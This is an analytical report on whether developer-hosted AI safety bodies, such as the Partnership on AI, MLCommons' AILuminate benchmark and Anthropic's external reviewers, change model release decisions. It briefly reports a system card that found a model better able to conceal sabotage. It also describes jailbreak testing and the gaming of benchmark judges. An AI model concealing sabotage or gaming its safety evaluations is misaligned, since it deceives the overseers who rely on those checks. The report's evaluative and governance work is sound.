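# Whether AI safety bodies hosted by developers influence deployment decisions

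## What these bodies are and how a release is decided

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They also fund, host or admit organisations that are meant to bring outside judgement to that work. This report calls a safety body "hosted" if a developer, or a foundation or association that developers fund, houses it, pays for it, appoints it or admits it to its premises. A deployment decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model or feature, or to put safeguards on it. Deployment includes use inside the company.

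Hosted bodies do very different kinds of work. The Partnership on AI writes voluntary guidance for developers. MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that uses a common set of tests to give different models comparable safety scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, passes information between companies. Project Glasswing is a consortium that formed around a model with restricted access. Advisory councils give advice, and outside evaluators test developers' models or practices. Some evaluators now have staff working inside the companies. Binding decisions are rare, and the main example is OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a release.

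What a safety body can change depends a good deal on when it is involved in the release process. Guidance can reach a developer long before a given model exists, but a binding vote comes at the very end, when the company has spent the money and probably picked a launch date.

### The steps of a release

Many developers describe that process in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company measures and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The example below is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, with comparisons to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026)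 at several points.

The process begins with tests. Capability tests measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, for example whether it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure whether the model's filters and refusals hold when people try to get round them. Google DeepMind compares its results with "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose severe risk without added protections, and sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before the next round of testing. Outsiders can supply or run the tests. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Outside testers' level of access varies widely.

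A bad result during testing seldom has to end a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as a loop in which the developer responds to unacceptable risk by adding protections and assessing the model again, and halts deployment if the risk stays too high. An outside finding will therefore tend to lead to an extra safeguard. Stopped releases are likely to be much rarer than added safeguards, even if the outsiders are very good at their job.

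The next step is the internal safety recommendation. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company also commits to "usually" seeking feedback from trusted external parties. This is the second point at which outsiders can contribute, but it is informal, since Anthropic picks the people and has no duty to publish their comments. Google DeepMind's staff prepare a comparable assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. For a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, they must add a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe to deploy in a particular setting.

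At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting deployment plans. Google DeepMind allows external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. Elsewhere, Google says that model releases are approved in a Launch Review forum. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, objects that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also criticises the framework for involving outside experts only "as needed", without specifying when or with what information.

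That vagueness is common. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. They found it unclear in most frameworks who held the final decision or a veto. This makes it hard for outsiders to know whom to persuade. The scores predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and companies may do more or less than they commit to in writing.

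Board review at Anthropic is ordinarily closer to notification than approval. After approving a risk report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust to have no financial interest in the company and, in time, to elect a majority of its board. The policy gives people outside management a real veto in only one situation. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve going ahead when the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger given the risks other AI systems already pose. Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider what rival models can already do, but it requires no extra approval when they use that argument.

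The public sees the outcome in a system card, a report the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes fuller risk reports every three to six months rather than with each launch, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly.

Developers often release models in stages. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has relevant safeguards lifted. Staging gives outside bodies another chance to influence deployment, because a developer can still widen, narrow or withdraw access when partners report their findings.

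Anthropic's formal external review comes oddly late in this sequence. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board and the Trust, normally after the executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. For now, a harsh review is more likely to influence the next report or model than the one it covers.

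Such a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review on its own initiative (Anthropic, 2026).

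All these steps concern public release, or reports on models already in use, but companies often use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that far less is known about how companies make that choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 describes a review before internal deployment. But a body that first sees a model in the weeks before launch is too late to influence the decision to use it internally.

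Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a person who led the rewrite conceded that the company bore responsibility for an impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle but expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

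A hosted body can point to a broken promise more easily than to a bad judgement call. But executives who have room for judgement can act on a good argument that no rule anticipated.

### Influence as a difference between two decisions

A body influences a deployment decision if the developer would have decided differently had the body never existed or never been consulted. What the developer would have decided in that case can't be observed, so it has to be inferred.

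Suppose an outside tester reports on a Monday that a certain phrasing defeats a model's biology filter, and the developer repairs the filter and launches on Friday, as planned. The outside tester's report changed the released model only if the company's own testers would have missed the flaw before launch, and readers could not tell from the press release whether that was the case.

The simple test works less well in other situations. Two evaluators may independently report the same flaw. Removing either one would then leave the decision unchanged, so a strict reading of the test credits neither, even though together they affected it. A developer may also repair a model before testing because it knows the testers are coming, so the testers have influence that no finding records. And companies choose many of their own advisers, so a run of accepted recommendations might only mean that the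 company invited people who already agreed with it.

The cases use a scale of four levels, which is this reference's own:

- **0:** no change shown
- **1:** a test, document or safeguard changed
- **2:** timing or access changed
- **3:** a deployment stopped

Level 0 means that the available evidence doesn't show influence, though there may have been some. A delay that ends in release is level 2. Level 3 requires the developer to cancel or withdraw the deployment, so an open-ended pause stays at level 2 until that happens. The body must also have caused the change. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the reason was that safety and security measures should keep up with development. This is a major change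 of timing, but a hosted body earns a score for it only if somebody can show that the body's work led to it.

The scale also measures change without judging whether it was an improvement. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. An outside auditor who reported the same lapse and got the same response would score 1, though it is debatable whether the extension improved safety.

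### Weighing the evidence

The strongest evidence of influence is a documented change that a reader can trace to a finding. The evaluator describes a weakness, and the developer's records or a later version of the safeguard show the repair. This evidence is stronger still if a draft or launch plan from before the finding survives, because it gives some indication of what the company was about to decide. The next strongest evidence is agreement between the host and the body that a change was made for the stated reason. Their interests are partly separate, although the account may make both look good. A claim by only one of them is weaker. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, since companies change their plans before a launch for many reasons, and a delay that follows a critical report may be due more to a shortage of computing power.

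Developers sometimes report that a finding did not affect a deployment decision. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some misaligned behaviours, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, and said that none reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. This is useful evidence that the findings did not change the decision to deploy, though it is the developer's own account of its reasoning.

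Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator influenced a release. An evaluator who finds a way to extract weapons instructions from a model cannot responsibly publish the method, and may also have signed an agreement not to disclose the model's design. If the developer fixes the problem before launch, the evaluation's most consequential finding could leave no public trace. Redaction, the removal of material from an evaluator's report at the developer's request before publication, can have the same effect, whether or not the developer has a good reason for the request.

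The host has good reasons to overstate the body's influence. Customers and regulators are more likely to trust a model that outsiders have examined, and the phrase "informed by external experts" is easy to write. Evaluators and councils also benefit from overstating their influence, because they need to show funders that their work matters. The host has some reason to understate it too, since a company that credits an outsider with catching a serious flaw admits that its own staff missed it. On balance the incentive to exaggerate looks stronger, so an unsupported claim from the host should not raise a score much.

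### Independence, governance and legitimacy

A body is independent if it can reach and voice a conclusion that its host dislikes. This depends on who funds it, who appoints its members, who controls access to models and staff, and who decides what it may publish. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address all of these. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The company selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

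The rules exclude teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that gets most of its income from these companies could still qualify. Another weakness is that the rules do not mention fees for the review itself.

A more independent body's findings are more credible to outsiders and harder for the developer to ignore. But independence can also reduce the body's influence if the developer, unable to control it, shares less information with it or involves it later.

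Governance concerns who votes and who can dissolve the body or rewrite its mandate. Even a council of entirely independent people has weak governance if the company can disband it at will. Google's AGI Futures Council, which advises the board and management on the long-term development of AI, draws its members from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It has access to the right people, but no outside group to object if they ignore it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the powers that the Trust gained in April rest on a document that the board can amend. A body with a secure mandate can give unwelcome advice without risking its existence. But a body with many voting members, especially competing companies, may agree only on recommendations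 that all of them already follow.

Legitimacy depends on who is represented and whether outsiders have reason to accept the result. A multi-stakeholder body includes people from outside the industry, such as academics, civil society or affected groups, in its work or governance. Giving public reasons also helps, because outsiders can then check the argument without trusting the person who made it. A broadly representative forum can be legitimate even if it relies on company money, while a skilled, independent evaluator may represent nobody. Companies may find it embarrassing to defy a legitimate body, and regulators can adopt what it produces. But such a body works more slowly, and a company will hesitate to show an unreleased model to a group that includes its critics and competitors.

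Some argue that when a safety body is close to the developer that hosts it, the developer listens to it more but the public trusts it less. People inside the company see problems early, while changing course is still easy, and executives speak more freely to advisers who will not embarrass them. But these advisers may soften a warning to keep their access, and the public cannot tell whether a mild warning has been softened.

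The argument is plausible, but it treats closeness as a single quantity, when access, funding and the right to publish can vary separately. An evaluator could work inside a company with wide access and still be funded from elsewhere and hold a contractual right to publish. A distant body can also have influence if a regulator, large customers or the company's own employees support it. Anthropic wants external reviewers' judgements to carry weight with its employees as well as the public, and at least 200 of those employees receive the unredacted risk report. They can compare the reviewer's criticism with the full text and raise the matter with the people who sign off.

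## The Partnership on AI and its guidance on releasing models

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit in San Francisco, is far removed from any release decision. It brings together companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups to write voluntary guidance. Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft formed it in September 2016. Apple took a board seat in January 2017, when Tom Gruber, who worked on Siri, joined with six others, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Apple and those five companies funded the early years with multi-year grants. By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, and VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

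### Board, money and members

The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations, so neither group can outvote the other. The roster in Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, which predates some changes in August 2025, had nine of each. The company directors came from Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, the Ford Foundation and the University of Pretoria.

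In August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced new directors from Google DeepMind and IBM as those companies' earlier representatives left, so both companies remained represented on the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair for years, followed by Jerremy Holland of Apple. In early 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed a chair from further outside the industry, Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development.

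Directors approve the overall strategy and every membership application, but they do not decide what individual projects recommend. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* presents this as protection against founding companies blocking advice that would cost them money. It offers less protection during drafting, when member companies' experts help write the text. In 2020 VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whose views they are reading.

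Companies supplied 80% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2024 and philanthropy 14%, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 2025, companies supplied 53% and philanthropy 47%, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These percentages do not show whether foundations gave more or companies gave less. Total revenue in 2024 was $9.0 million, so the corporate share was roughly $7.2 million. The organisation had 28 employees that year, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026).

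The main corporate contributions are not tied to particular projects, so a company cannot buy a favourable paper on a subject of its choice. But it can stop giving, and the Partnership has had little money to spare. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, as net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. It returned to a surplus in 2024.

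The Partnership had 128 partners in 16 countries at the end of 2024 and added 13 in 2025. The list in its 2025 report includes Amazon, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as UNICEF, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its membership is much broader than that of the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only developers. Anthropic and xAI are not on the list, so guidance that every partner followed would still not reach all the frontier developers. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a director of the Partnership in 2017.

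### How the guidance sorts models

The Partnership's main attempt to shape releases is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used in many applications. The Partnership on AI (2023) published a first version in London on 24 October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Civil society groups, academics and technical experts from Meta, Microsoft and other companies helped develop it. The public could comment until 15 January 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2023).

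The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added advice for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them, because commenters wanted more attention to companies other than the original developer. The added advice focused particularly on open models. That year, the Partnership and the software platform GitHub also held a workshop where more than 50 experts discussed safeguards for open models.

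A developer uses the guidance through a website, Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which produces a list of practices from a few answers about the model. The developer first chooses a level of capability:

- **Specialized Narrow Purpose** covers models with a tightly limited task and low potential for harm, such as music generators.
- **Advanced Narrow and General Purpose** covers chatbots, image and voice generators, and some scientific models. The examples include GPT-4 and Claude.
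- **Paradigm-shifting or Frontier** covers general-purpose models that go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

Under the guidance, a developer unsure between two levels should pick the higher one. Even so, the guidance puts some of the strongest chatbots of 2023 in the middle level, and the top level depends on the developer's own view of what counts as a significant advance. Another sign of a frontier model is that users can have it execute commands or act directly in the real world. Read literally, that would put many of today's coding agents in the top level, including some far from the best available.

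The developer then chooses a type of release. "Open access" means publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. "Restricted API and hosted access" means the developer keeps the weights and people use the model through a controlled service. The guidance also has categories for research releases and for "closed development", in which only staff and a few outside testers have access. A company that releases a model in phases should return to the guidance at each phase, and it should go through the practices again when it makes a major update.

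### What it recommends for open and restricted models

Each list separates baseline practices, the minimum for meeting the guidance, from recommended practices that go further. Take a developer that wants to publish the weights of a music generator. Its baseline practices before release include:

- looking for new risks, partly through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
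- setting up a risk management process that covers when a model should not be released
- testing for unfairness, harmful outputs and foreseeable misuse, and adapting the deployment plan to the results
- publishing the test results and a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's computing power, size, architecture and approach to training data
- building in safety features that users cannot easily remove, where the model's purpose makes this relevant

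Under the baseline, the developer should also pay the people who label its data more than the local living wage. The recommended extras include a licence that prohibits harmful uses and a test of whether outsiders could undo the safety features by training the model further.

If the developer offers the same music generator only through its own service, the list begins in almost the same way, with the search for new risks, security testing, a risk management process and internal evaluation. The big difference comes after release, when the developer can limit access to a restricted service and watch for misuse. If it has published the weights, it has in effect no way to shut down the systems that other people build, as the guidance acknowledges. Monitoring is only a recommended practice for open specialised models and may amount to reading user feedback on public forums, so most of the protection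 has to be in place on the day of release.

Two of the baseline practices directly concern deployment decisions: having a rule on when not to release a model, and changing the plan in response to test results. But the developer writes the rule, runs the tests and decides how much the results matter. It also chooses its model's category, so the Partnership never has to see the model. A company could conscientiously follow the whole list for a specialised model and still launch it unchanged and on schedule.

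### Evidence that members used it

The Partnership's 2024 report, which covers the first full year after the guidance was published, gives no example of a release that the guidance changed, although the Partnership has good reason to publicise one. The report instead lists government agencies that cited the Partnership's work and members that applied a different framework. The guidance also appears in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but a listing does not mean that a developer used it.

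The deployment guidance therefore scores 0 (no change shown) on the scale of influence. The score is based mainly on the Partnership's account of its own work, not on a line-by-line search of members' safety frameworks, system cards and release statements. Such a search might find a practice that a company borrowed from the guidance.

The Partnership's work on the guidance seems to have slowed. As of August 2026, the newest post on its *Workstream* page for the subject was from November 2024. Related work has continued, including a 2025 report on how developers document the effects of their models after deployment.

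The evidence is better for the other framework, which covers synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered). Signatories had to write a case study on how its recommendations applied to their work. By the end of 2024 the Partnership had published 16, including some from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and Google contributed to a later round. One set dealt with labels and other ways of telling an audience that AI has changed what they are looking at, which are safeguards on a released product.

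The Partnership required these case studies, so companies produced public documents that they might not have written otherwise. A generous reader could score that as 1. But a case study of a label does not show that the company would have launched without the label. In the 2024 report, an OpenAI manager praised the framework for helping to work out collective answers but did not name a decision that it had changed.

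### Access Now's resignation

Some members had lost patience with the Partnership years before the deployment guidance appeared. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined in 2019 and resigned on 13 October 2020. It had been wary from the start. Its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* described ethical principles as only a first step that needed to be backed by binding safeguards.

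In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also had not seen the Partnership encourage companies to consult civil society systematically, and it thought civil society's role inside the organisation was shrinking. This testimony is useful because Access Now had spent a year in the meetings, but one member would not necessarily know about every change inside a company. Access Now also left because it wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's output could never match that position. It might well have left even if the Partnership was having a mild effect on companies.

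Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had only been running programmes for two years. She said that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. As an example, she said that companies such as Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. Entering a contest is a smaller step than changing a product. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check the claim.

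Facial recognition shows the difficulty. In June 2020, during large protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft, which both had seats on the Partnership's board, announced that they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. These were real restrictions on deployment, but the companies made them without a recommendation from the Partnership. It had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. The Partnership looks for consensus, and its members were unlikely to agree on a recommendation because they included both well-known vendors and groups campaigning for bans.

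Access Now's departure damaged the Partnership's credibility somewhat but did not threaten its existence. Members of companies' own advisory councils have also used leaving as a form of pressure. Other campaign groups stayed in the Partnership, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which was still a partner in 2025.

### Whether it works slowly, through norms

Lyons's reply suggests a more general defence of such bodies, which is that although the Partnership can't stop a launch, it may gradually change what developers, regulators and customers consider normal. Once most companies publish test results, a company that refuses has to explain why. If influence works this way, looking for changed launch dates will miss most of it.

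The argument is reasonable, and no single release should be expected to prove it. But it has to be testable, or it could excuse a body that had no effect. One prediction is that practices that were rare before October 2023 should appear in members' documents afterwards. The "key ingredient list" would be a fair test, particularly if a developer used the term or published the same combination of details. Finding red teaming in those documents would show little, because developers already did it. Even a close match could mislead, because experts from Meta and Microsoft helped draft the guidance and may have described what their employers were already doing.

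If the guidance influences members, they should also adopt its practices earlier or more fully than non-members. Two non-members, Anthropic and xAI, form a small comparison group, but the comparison is imperfect because cautious companies may be more likely to join. The one relevant result so far does not support the prediction, since Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework their highest score. Their study did not measure compliance with the Partnership's guidance, but it suggests that a company can develop a relatively thorough framework without being a member.

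The Partnership's most promising route to influencing releases is probably through governments. In 2024 several US agencies cited its work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of State. That November, the Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* proposed the deployment guidance as a model for European rules, and the 2025 report lists work on shaping the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the year's achievements. A citation only shows that an official found the work useful. To credit the Partnership with a changed release, somebody would have to trace a provision from the guidance into the code, then show that a developer altered a test or safeguard to comply with it. Drafts and consultation responses might make it possible to trace the provision, but showing why the developer made the change would probably require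 its own records.

The Partnership was young in 2020, as Lyons said, but it is now ten years old, and its deployment guidance is three. Developers replace their leading models several times a year, so a norm that takes five years to become established will come too late for many releases, although a good habit of testing or disclosure would carry over to later ones. In October 2025 the Partnership set up an expert council to support its "excellence and independence", according to Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page for announcements. A public record of which members follow which parts of the guidance would do more to show whether the guidance works.

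## MLCommons AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, tests companies' models itself, whereas the Partnership on AI leaves developers to test their own models and decide what the results mean. For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons sends dangerous requests to chatbots from different companies, counts the harmful answers and turns the count into a grade from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's technical paper, says that a single overall grade should help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I release this system?"

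### Who pays for it and who writes it

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware that began in 2018. By June 2026 it had more than 125 members and affiliates, according to an announcement by Gimlet Labs (2026), a new member. MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations. Sponsors pay for AILuminate, and sponsors of the first version could choose to have their systems included in the published results.

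Only one of the ten directors on MLCommons' *Leadership* page in December 2025 came from a university, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the board as balancing academia, small companies and large ones. The president, Peter Mattson, is an engineer at Google, and other directors worked for Meta, NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm and Alibaba. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was on the board.

Both companies, along with Google, Meta and Microsoft, have taken part in the working group that develops AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Participants also include universities and research organisations such as RAND and SaferAI, and one of the technical paper's many co-authors works at the European Commission's AI Office. The group is open to anyone and decides on the benchmark's design, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. A developer's staff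 can therefore help define what counts as a harmful answer before MLCommons grades that developer's chatbot.

### How a chatbot gets its grade

The group first wrote a standard that sorts harmful answers into 12 categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that can cause mass casualties. Another five cover non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on the setting, and a company can leave them out if they don't matter for its product.

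For most crimes, a chatbot may give information about the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rule is looser for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, which passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

Three outside suppliers produced most of the prompts. The 24,000 English prompts are split evenly between a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Developers can use the practice set to find weaknesses in their models, but MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that they can't train a model to pass it.

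MLCommons' software sends the official prompts to a chatbot, and several language models act as a jury on its answers. MLCommons trained some of these judges on examples that people had labelled, with three people voting on each answer. It also adjusts for how confident a judge is, using the entropy of its verdict:

H = −Σ p log p

The values of p are the probabilities that the judge gives to "safe" and "unsafe". Using natural logarithms, a judge that is 95% sure has an entropy of about 0.2, and one that is evenly split has about 0.69. MLCommons can make the judges stricter or more lenient by moving the entropy threshold.

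MLCommons chose to make the jury strict, so it seldom passes a harmful answer but wrongly marks many harmless ones as violations. MLCommons does not reveal which models make up the jury or how their votes are combined, because a developer could otherwise build the same jury into its product as a filter and get a perfect score even if the product still gave some harmful answers.

The chatbot's score, S, is the percentage of its answers that the jury marks as violations. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

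S* = S(chatbot) / S(reference)

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two small, widely available models earn a grade of Good.

The paper does not give a reference score, but the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test of resistance to attack, imply one of about 15.4%. If the same reference applied to the 12,000 official prompts, a chatbot that gave 1,200 violating answers would score 10%, or about 0.65 times the reference. That would earn a Good, the grade for ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. To reach Very Good, the developer would have to cut the violating answers to about 920.

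If the small models improved and the reference score fell to 6%, the chatbot's ratio would rise to 1.67 and its grade would drop to Fair, even though its answers had not changed. Only the top grade, Excellent, does not depend on the reference. It allows violations in at most 0.1% of answers, or 12 out of 12,000.

### The published grades

MLCommons launched version 1.0 on 4 December 2024. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems:

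| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% of answers or fewer, whatever the reference | None |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
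| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without the added moderation |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | OLMo 7B |

The two Mistral models went from Fair to Good when a filter checked their outputs. A developer could therefore improve its grade with a fairly ordinary safeguard, without retraining the model. The list does not show whether Mistral or anyone else added a filter to a product because of a grade.

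All 15 systems were already public when MLCommons tested them, so the grades came too late to influence their release. The grades could still have led a developer to add a safeguard or to treat its next model differently. The developers have since replaced these models. MLCommons added testing in French in early 2025, graded more models that May, and by May 2026 counted 109 models across its family of benchmarks.

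### Jailbreaks and agents

Version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark tests how models respond when users try to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. MLCommons grades each system on ordinary harmful requests and again under attack, and calls the difference the ["Resilience Gap"]. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Six of those fell by two grades, five of them from Good to Poor. No system got a grade above Good under attack.

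MLCommons removed the systems' names from these results, which would otherwise be awkward for a developer. It says its policy for benchmarks still in development is to concentrate on open-weight models and not to identify them. This is fair to companies while the method may still change, but it prevents customers from avoiding the weakest system and journalists from asking its developer for an explanation.

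MLCommons is also working on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In 2025 it helped run a summit on agents. It asked participants to imagine they were in charge of launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds, and to say which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch it (MLCommons, 2025).

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), one result of this work, describes a ladder of tests for agents that do a specific job. An agent must first show in research tests that it might be able to do the job. MLCommons would then build a more reliable test of whether the agent can do it. Later rungs cover whether the agent stays within its assigned task, protects confidential information, leaves the user in control, copes with unusual situations and resists attack.

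By December 2025 no agent had advanced to the first of the more reliable tests. Agents for airline booking, retail orders and telephone support failed too often in the research tests, and the evidence on agents running a vending machine was unclear. Testing competence before security makes sense for a buyer, who has no use for a secure agent that can't do the job, but less sense for safety, because an incompetent agent with access to a payment system can do harm long before it qualifies for a security test.

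### How a grade could become a release condition

AILuminate scores 0 on the scale of influence because neither the technical paper nor the published results identify a release that changed in response to a grade. The score is based on MLCommons' own publications. A system card that traced a fix to an AILuminate result would raise it to 1.

A grade would affect deployment most directly if a developer adopted it as a rule. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests that organisations block a deployment if a model has become more vulnerable to the most important kinds of attack, and send it for manual review if its results under different testing conditions differ by more than 15 percentage points. A developer could similarly require a Good overall and a Very Good on weapons. If it put that requirement in its published safety framework, it could be fined under California's SB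 53 for ignoring it.

But AILuminate would fit only part of such a framework, because it tests safeguards and not capabilities. A model capable of explaining how to make a weapon could get an Excellent grade by always refusing, so the grade could only support the case for its safeguards.

Buyers can also pressure developers to act on a grade. MLCommons (2026) is developing a Global Assurance Program and encourages organisations to use AILuminate's results and risk labels when they assess vendors. Suppose a bank refused to buy any chatbot graded below Good. The developer could still release a chatbot graded Fair to other customers, but if enough of them had the same rule, it would have a commercial reason to add a filter before release. An insurer could have a similar effect by charging more to cover a poorly graded system.

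Governments could go further by requiring a grade in public contracts or by law. Singapore's government is already involved in the benchmark, since MLCommons developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, which is guidance on implementing an international standard for managing AI systems. MLCommons wants the guidance to show how benchmarks can inform development and check whether systems are ready to deploy. If a regulator or large buyer then required companies to follow the standard, benchmarking could become hard to avoid, though companies might be free to choose a benchmark other than AILuminate.

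MLCommons has one small form of control over deployment. If a developer advertises a grade, the product's weights, system prompt and safety features must match those that MLCommons tested. A developer that breaks the rules can face a public correction or a permanent ban from the benchmark. These penalties might discourage a company from quietly removing a filter after the test, but only if the company values the right to advertise its grade.

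### Objections

A relative grade can make a whole industry look safe, because if every model is equally bad, they all get a Good. MLCommons acknowledges that a good grade means low risk compared with available models, and expects the standard to rise as the reference models improve. Relative grading does reduce the effect of one kind of jury error. The jury wrongly flags harmless answers from both the tested system and the reference models, so much of that error cancels out when MLCommons divides one score by the other. Even so, a system's margin of error can span more than one grade, which would make a strict pass mark hard to defend.

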